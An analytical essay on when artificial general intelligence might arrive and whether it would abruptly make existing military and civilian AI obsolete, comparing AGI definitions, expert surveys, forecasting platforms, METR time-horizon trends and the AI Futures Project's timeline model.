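# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and whether it would make existing AI systems obsolete at once

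## What the claim says, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers, forecasters and defence officials disagree about when it will arrive and what it will do to the systems already in use. One claim is that AGI will arrive by some near date, in a sudden leap that will make the military and civilian AI then in use obsolete at once. A government that believed this would have little reason to buy a drone fleet this year, and a hospital would have little reason to install a diagnostic system it expected to scrap next year.

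In its strong form, the claim is that AGI will appear suddenly and immediately make existing military and civilian AI worthless. The weak form is that existing systems will lose value over some years as better ones come into use, which is close to a truism because ordinary software has always aged like that. Most of what is worth testing is whether AGI would appear suddenly and whether existing systems would then be worthless.

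People who come near the strong form are easier to find than people who state it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre, a vice president at the American research institute RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". His example was a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in enemy cyber defences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike". But he said only that this might happen, and he never said that present forces would be worthless. Another of his five problems is much nearer the weak form. In it, militaries get access to AGI and adopt it at scale, and balances such as the one between hiders and finders shift. He also urged the government to get AI into the hands of operators so that they could experiment with it, which suggests he didn't expect all of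 today's AI to become useless soon.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be decisive, meaning that its holder could impose its will on rivals despite their existing forces. That is still narrower than claiming that every system in service, including civilian ones, would become worthless.

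For the strong form to be true, four things have to hold:

1. A date: AGI, by some stated definition, arrives by a given year.
2. A leap: it arrives well ahead of where the earlier trend pointed.
3. Conversion: somebody turns the leap into usable systems, such as weapons with trained crews or software that a bank actually runs.
4. Loss of value: the systems already in service stop being worth using or keeping.

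Each of these can hold while the next one fails. If, for illustration, each of the four is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole claim is about 24 percent likely. The weak form of the claim does not require the leap.

### The date depends on the threshold

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined threshold. The thresholds differ a great deal. OpenAI defines AGI in its charter, but its chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining the term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a two-part test, which the institute put to its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

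AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's survey of 2,778 researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers its newest round. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, uses a threshold made up of four separate tests in its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, which is now labelled "weakly general AI".

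The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, mostly drops the term AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a sequence of milestones instead, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest wording for some of them.

| Threshold | Wording | What a system at the threshold may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | A price that makes it worth using |
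| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute panel | A commercial system that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance, on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks", with "inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" | Physical skills; a price below a human's wage |
| High-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts | "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task", as AI Futures Project quote it; more cheaply too, according to Portfolio | Actual use in workplaces |
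| Weakly general AI, Metaculus (earlier wording) | One system that passes "a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", scores "90% or more" on the Winograd Schema Challenge (a test of common sense in reading), reaches the "75th percentile" in SAT mathematics, and learns to "explore all 24 rooms" of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | The ability to do any particular job |
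| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | A leading lab "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding" | Judgement about which experiments to run |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | A lab "would rather fire all their human researchers and rely solely on automated AI researchers", sooner than keep the world's best humans without AI | Skills outside AI research |
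| Top-expert-dominating AI, AI Futures Project | "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | Physical skills; enough computing power to run at scale |

A system could pass the Metaculus tests and still be of no interest to a military commander or a hospital manager. By contrast, the definition of high-level machine intelligence includes low cost, so a forecast of it already contains part of the loss-of-value link. Metaculus also has a stricter question about a "general AI system". *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises that question's definition as too strict in one way and too loose in another. Its robotics requirement could make it harder to meet than a standard based on remote office work, but it doesn't require pursuing long tasks or having new scientific ideas.

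Wording varies even within one source. A footnote on the Forecasting Research Institute's page uses "top human performance" where the main text uses the 90th percentile. The definition of top-expert-dominating AI changed from "at least as good as" in 2025 to "better than" by November 2026.

Small changes of this sort can matter a lot. When AI Impacts polled researchers in late 2024, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 56 years earlier than the median date for the automation of every occupation. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not clearly explain why the gap was so wide. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. A date for "AGI" is nearly useless unless it specifies the threshold being forecast.

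### What would count as a leap

To tell a leap from fast progress one needs a trend, and two measures supply most of the trends in this debate.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model's success falls to the chosen rate. In May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This means that the model succeeds about four times in five on software tasks that would take a skilled person that long, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

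If AI will one day beat humans at coding tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, but a number that doubles at regular intervals never does. The AI Futures Project therefore lets the doublings speed up in its model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the setting for this speed-up could by itself move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and that time horizon is probably too poorly defined to fix the setting. The AI Futures Project has since conceded much of this and now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

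The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one score per model, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch combines them because a single benchmark can't distinguish the best models once they all score near 100 percent. Unlike hours, ECI points are not a natural unit, so a score means something only beside other scores or as a rate of change. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year. It also found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is some sign that the index tracks something customers pay for, although revenue has other drivers.

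A discontinuity is a sudden advance beyond the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. At 15 points a year, a model that scored 30 points above the trend line would be a discontinuity of two years. Steady acceleration, by contrast, makes the trend steeper without a sudden jump. Lifland and colleagues, working from an estimate by METR, think AI's own contribution now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, so that what used to take a year now takes about seven months.

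Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who agree on the date of AGI can disagree completely about how long takeoff will last, and even a correct date would be little help in estimating that length. Anthony (2020) opened the Metaculus question on the date, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* By late October 2025, the question's page also carried a forecast of 32.8 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligence, with a range from about nine months to eleven years.

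The simulations behind the AI Futures Project forecast of 2025 have the same spread. In some, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power is available. The result depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. If better taste were the only thing driving progress after full automation, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20 percent longer than the one before in the median case, so there would be no runaway acceleration. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings got faster.

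A near date is evidence for a leap, though. Across all the simulations, 17 percent had a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier and more dramatic scenario. The share rose to 35 percent among simulations in which AI overtook human coders as early as 2027, so most of these early cases still lacked a loop that strong. Similarly, in the newest forecast, from November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown, but their odds on top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

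How sudden a takeoff looks also depends on who is watching. A two-year takeoff is gradual for the engineers in the lab, who see every intermediate model, but effectively sudden for a navy that needs ten years to replace a class of ships.

### From a leap to obsolete systems

If the leap happens, the new system will at first be only a model on a company's servers, and a design for a better interceptor missile will still have to be built. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, calls the civilian version of this delay the "diffusion gap", meaning the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does even half of them. The gap covers releasing the system, getting past regulators, and fitting it to each use. Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that it is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten.

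These are one writer's guesses, but he is not sceptical about AGI and gives even odds that it will arrive by 2034. He compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs. Early AI has spread faster. The gap could also close quickly if AI became extremely good at organising its own adoption, which is the best reason to think conversion might not be slow.

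Even successful conversion would not prove that existing systems lose their value. A system is obsolete when it is no longer worth using or keeping because a rival system defeats it or replaces it at acceptable cost. Inferiority alone does not make a system obsolete. Plenty of inferior equipment stays in service for decades because it does its job and nobody has a cheaper alternative.

An opponent can defeat a system. A country's air defences stop working when an adversary fields something that gets past them, not when a lab trains a better model. If no adversary has the new capability, or if the defender gets it at the same time, the old system may keep most of its value. But defeat can be abrupt, and Mitre's cyber strike is probably the strongest case for the word "suddenly". A single flaw may be present in every copy of a program, and an attacker who finds it can use it without manufacturing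 anything. The defender may be able to patch the flaw, in which case the system keeps its value despite the defeat.

Owners decide when to replace an AI system with a better one, and price matters as much as quality. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a system can count as AGI even if it costs five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Under the AI Futures Project's test, AI can count as top-expert-dominating even if covering a tenth of American remote jobs would take half of the country's AI computing power. A narrow program that reads X-rays or sorts invoices for a fraction of a cent could therefore stay in use well after either kind of AI arrives, because the newer system would have more valuable work to do.

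A system can also become too expensive to keep even when nothing better is available, for example because the supplier ends support or the people who understood it leave. AGI could cause this indirectly. If it gives attackers much better tools, an old hospital network may cost more to secure than it is worth, even though it works as well as before.

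## Arrival dates from expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Most published dates for AGI are judgements, produced by asking a group of people for probabilities and combining their answers into one year. The choice of group and the method of combining answers both affect the result, and the wording of the question can shift it by half a century.

### How a judgement forecast is made

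AI Impacts has conducted the longest-running survey of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It fielded the newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that invitations went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

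According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its survey invitation is vague about the topic so that people who worry about AI are not especially drawn to it, and the group pays respondents to raise the response rate. Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. On questions about dates, some respondents give probabilities for fixed years, while others give years for fixed probabilities. AI Impacts keeps both versions because it found early on that seemingly trivial wording changes altered the answers.

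Each respondent gives only a few points on a probability curve, so AI Impacts infers the rest of each curve and combines the curves into one. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve passes 50 percent, but it doesn't reflect a consensus. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, the individual curves vary so much that almost any combination of year and probability roughly matches some respondent's view.

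The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same panel every month and reports results for experts, superforecasters and the general public separately. The superforecasters earned that label through accurate forecasts about geopolitics, most of them in an earlier tournament and the rest on a public website. Experts gave the first three surveys more thought than most polls get. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote out their reasons.

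Anyone can join Metaculus, so its forecasters are self-selected. Each draws a probability curve over possible dates and can change it at any time, which keeps the crowd's forecast current. The site displays the crowd's median and the range that covers its middle half.

### The newest dates

In the December 2024 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2042. According to Portfolio, the corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, which makes the change between surveys easier to trust than any single date. The largest change, between 2022 and 2023, is slightly harder to interpret because the group also widened its pool from two venues to six in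 2023.

A median in the early 2040s has a precedent, though. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts typically gave even odds of arrival by a date between 2040 and 2050. The surveys sampled different people, so the later dates given in 2016 and 2022 don't necessarily mean that opinion across the field changed twice.

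The 2042 date is probably later than the field as a whole believed. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Researchers at these companies seem to think differently from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading labs. In the 2023 round, people who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often than average and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. The survey's answers were already 21 months old at publication. This doesn't show that the earlier dates are right, because lab researchers see unreleased models but also have a stake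 in their employers' success.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using the strict definition with the 90th-percentile professional and the limit on cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050.

It is tempting to read this as even odds by 2050. But the year applies only within the 80 percent of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the chance by 2050 is

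0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40 percent.

The experts' conditional quartiles were 2039 and 2065, so the same multiplication gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. For even odds overall, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 percent (0.50 / 0.80). This is halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at roughly 2057 or 2058. These figures are approximate because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't give exactly the median expert's combined view. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40 percent chance of AGI by that year.

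The remaining 20 percent covers AGI after 2100, no AGI at all, and AGI that most panelists refuse to call by that name. Asking panelists to predict their own panel's judgment has caused problems before. An early question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 70 percent of panelists will vote "slow" has not given slow progress a 70 percent chance. The institute revised its report, as a commenter acknowledges under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a forum post, also argued that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI. The 2026 question avoids the first problem by asking for a probability, although strictly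 it is still a forecast of what panelists will say.

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions gave a median date of October 2032 for the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, repeats the criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine. The July median for the easier "weakly general" threshold was 23 August 2028.

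Both dates have moved later since early 2025. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By late October it was June 2033, and the middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 2028 to 2045, according to the page for Anthony's question. In a copy that Longterm Wiki made in March 2026, the median was September 2032. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026 in December 2024, and it moved about 20 months later over the next 19 months.

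| Forecast | When asked | Who answered | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | December 2024 | AI researchers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | December 2024 | AI researchers | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | 2047 if before 2100 |
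| Metaculus, general AI system | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |

### Tasks and occupations

The date in the table for when every occupation could be automated is 2098, which is 56 years after the date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, it should be possible to automate every occupation.

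AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents can't plausibly explain such a large gap. The gap also appeared in more than one survey. It was 105 years in 2022, when the date for occupations was 2164, and 69 years in 2023, when the date was 2116. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 774 responses for the 2023 date. The gap has shrunk with each survey but is still longer than the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence.

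*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests the date is later because automating all labour takes economic deployment as well as capability. That would fit if AI Impacts had asked when machines will actually have taken over, but Grace and colleagues describe occupations becoming fully automatable, which is about what machines could do. Perhaps respondents think of a benchmark problem when they hear "task", but of a nurse's whole working week, including the parts nobody writes down, when they hear "occupation". If so, asking about occupations may get them to consider difficulties they overlook when asked about tasks. They may also answer a question about what machines could do as if it were about what machines will do.

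Nobody knows which answer is nearer the truth, and averaging them to get 2070 would be meaningless. Quoting only 2042 as the date by which AI researchers expect AGI, or using only 2098 to dismiss the subject, omits the very different answer implied by another random set of the same researchers. Even the wording that produced the later date allows some chance of an early arrival. In the 2023 round, the combined curve reached 10 percent by 2027 for every task and by 2037 for every occupation.

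Under an easier definition of AGI, some researchers say it has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Under that definition, 22.3 percent said AGI already exists, and another 43.7 percent expected it within five years. Yet 52.4 percent said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so at least 18 percent of respondents must think both that AGI is here or close and that it needs a breakthrough. Some of those answers are hard to reconcile, and the sample is small.

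### Company leaders and "AGI 2027"

The nearest dates come from the companies building the systems. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its Astra model, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The hint included no test for whether AGI had arrived, although the definition in OpenAI's charter could supply one.

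OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, a narrower goal than AGI. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt examines that forecast in an essay on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*.

These companies raise money and recruit staff based on what they expect to build, so they benefit from predicting early dates. But telling the public that AGI is imminent also invites regulation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to it. If the companies did slow down, their predicted dates would move later.

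*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly review, the *State of AI Report*, lists nine forecasts for the coming year. One of them reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It comes with no definition of AGI, no probability and no one to judge whether it came true. Another forecast, which could be checked, is that an agent whose underlying model stays the same will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks once it has worked for customers for a month.

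If by late 2027 the best model could do most office work but cost ten times as much as a person, it would meet the Cybernews definition, which ignores price, but exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit. More than a fifth of the Cybernews respondents would have marked the forecast correct before 2027 began. The report will grade its forecasts in 2027, and if the next edition comes out in autumn, as this one did, it will do so some months before the year ends.

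*State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 forecasts graded since 2018, a strict hit rate of 48 percent. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the predicted events were, since getting half right is much more impressive for long shots than for safe bets. Vague forecasts have also been hard to grade. A 2018 forecast that deep learning would go on dominating discussion without major alternatives got a "partial", with the remark that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". Benaich discloses that he has invested in AI companies since 2013.

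Alexander's threshold for AGI in Astral Codex Ten is AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. People will argue about the 90 percent, but the forecast is detailed enough to be useful because they can score it. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Alexander's 2027 forecast would score 0.25² = 0.0625 if AGI has not arrived by the end of that year, and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it has.

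### How earlier forecasts fared

Hardly any predicted AGI dates have passed, so forecasters' accuracy has to be checked on their shorter-term predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) did this in October 2026 for the preceding 18 months. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared his own forecasts with those of superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and the public. The comparison includes forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark.

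| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
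| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months, which is a better record than their reputation for hype suggests. If the same delay applied proportionally to OpenAI's target of March 2028, the company would reach it between then and early 2031, though nobody has tested this pattern over so long a period.

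The worst miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it, which Todd says could take years, but if the solution is correct, the median was about 28 years too late. Todd had given the event a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

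The time-horizon result is less clear-cut than it looks. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, while the Forecasting Research Institute says METR added the Mythos preview on 8 May, when the institute's survey was still open. Mythos narrowly exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year but fell short of the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the forecasters had expected it to take the rest of the year to double, but it doubled in under three weeks.

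Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one held. He also misjudged how benchmark scores climb. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so someone who expects another two points each time will be far too low within a couple of steps.

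He graded himself and chose which questions to discuss. The misses also aren't independent, because a single strong model raises the mathematics score, the coding score and the time horizon together, and probably revenue too. But other evidence supports his conclusion. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that people in an earlier forecasting project, especially superforecasters, had underestimated how well models would score by June 2025 on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

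Forecasters deserve some credit for their predictions about GDP and jobs, which someone relying on benchmark scores might have gotten badly wrong. But this wasn't a hard test, because someone who had never heard of AI would also have predicted no large effects yet.

### From missed benchmarks to AGI dates

The panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030 and, assuming AGI arrives this century, expected it in 2050. Most of the expected wait for AGI therefore comes after AI can handle long software tasks. If AI reached the eight-hour mark in 2027 and the 20-year gap stayed the same, the AGI date would move three years earlier, to 2047.

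How far the date should move then depends on what the experts think will fill the other twenty years. If the remaining progress is more of the same, such as longer tasks and fewer errors, the misjudgement that made them late on benchmarks probably applies to the whole period, and the date should be much earlier. If AGI needs something that current benchmarks don't measure, such as learning on the job over months, a perfect FrontierMath score is weak evidence of when that ability will arrive. About half the Cybernews respondents seem to lean towards the second view. The correct forecasts on GDP and jobs don't show which view is right, because slow adoption would have held back the economic effects whether AGI was three years away or thirty.

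Forecasters have also begun to correct their own forecasts, so applying a full correction to them would partly double-count the adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average rating rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, the group that had been furthest behind. Superforecasters now expect the eight-hour mark in 2028, two years earlier than experts do.

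Metaculus forecasts suggest that not every forecast about AI errs on the slow side. Over the same months in which models were beating benchmark forecasts, the Metaculus crowd moved its date for a general AI system three years later. Its December 2024 median for weakly general AI, 11 December 2026, now looks too early judging by the crowd's newer forecasts. This one date is weak evidence, since half of all well-made medians should pass without the event, and the threshold includes an Atari game that companies have little reason to care about. Still, the same public can underestimate progress on test scores while expecting general ability too soon. The benchmark record is a good reason to think the panels' dates are probably some years too late, but it does not favor 2027 in particular.

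## Arrival dates from trend extrapolation and models

The case for AGI as early as 2027 rests mostly on extrapolating trends. Forecasters measure how capable models have been, estimate how fast that has changed, and extend the trend until it reaches some threshold. METR has measured capability carefully, but nobody has an equally careful way to decide which threshold counts as AGI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

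METR wanted to compare models released years apart, but no single benchmark was both easy enough for the oldest and hard enough for the newest. It therefore pooled three benchmarks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The one with the shortest tasks has 66 small steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The one with the longest, RE-Bench, is a set of research problems on which most human experts make progress if they get a full eight hours. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts them all on the same scale.

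For each model, METR then fits a curve of success against task length:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^k equals one quarter.

METR puts the Mythos preview's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80 percent horizon at 3.1 hours. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, the curve's slope, k, is about 0.84. The curve then gives 99 percent success only on tasks of about four minutes or less, and 12 percent success on tasks that take a working month. METR has not measured performance at either of these extremes, where a fitted curve is least reliable.

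METR estimates a doubling time by plotting the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's revised series of January 2026, lists GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent, so the January figures are a little high.

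METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and a model that completes nearly every task has few failures to show where its success rate drops. The Mythos figure is therefore a lower bound.

Estimates of the doubling time vary. Over the full series since 2019, horizons doubled about every seven months. METR's January figures give 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives median estimates of 4 months from Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, and 4.5 months from his colleague Eli Lifland. Over a year, these differences become large, because a seven-month doubling time means 3.3-fold growth in horizons, a four-month one means 8-fold, and an 89-day one means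 about 17-fold.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a rough check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

### From sixteen hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, and going from 3.1 hours to 167 takes 5.75. Counting from March 2026 gives these dates, which are arithmetic for illustration and not anyone's forecast:

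| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months: early 2027 | 17 months: summer 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months: spring 2027 | 23 months: early 2028 |
| 7 months | 24 months: early 2028 | 40 months: mid-2029 |

The dates span about two and a half years even though every cell starts from the same model. Small errors in the starting point change the dates much less. Naam gives the Mythos preview an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours instead of 3.1, and using that figure would make the middle date in the right-hand column about six weeks earlier.

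But reaching a month-long horizon on software tasks isn't the same as reaching AGI. METR's original study projected only that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, and Second Thoughts complains that readers turned this into a forecast of AGI in five years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) makes a similar point about full automation of AI research, a narrower goal than AGI. It calls 80 percent success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 unlikely, and argues that even a model that good would probably not lead to full automation of AI research by that date.

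Forecasters who use horizons have also had trouble choosing a threshold. Until early 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80 percent horizon of three years. He then cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time, though no measured horizon had changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. AGI covers far more than coding, so a threshold for AGI would be even harder to choose.

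### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project deals with this by simulating the research process. Its model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. If a better algorithm reaches the same capability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. Effective compute grows with more chips, more human researchers, and AI that speeds up the research. Each forecaster supplies a probability distribution for every uncertain quantity. The model runs many simulations from those distributions and produces a range of dates for each milestone, from the automated coder to superintelligence.

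The model needs an anchor, which is a way to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. At first the only anchor was METR's time horizon. In August 2026 the group added two more, and each forecaster now chooses how to weight the three.

The group's favourite anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity to follow is uplift minus 1. A simple version of the method assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

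(future uplift − 1) = (present uplift − 1) × 2^(months / doubling time)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. That difference must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The present uplift is the weakest of these inputs. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey from April 2026, Anthropic employees' answers averaged 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between these estimates. If the true value were 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would take almost 9 doublings and end in spring 2030.

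The doubling time also relies on employees' impressions. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the Mythos preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. Exaggeration by a constant proportion would not affect the trend, but if employees exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, the trend is too steep.

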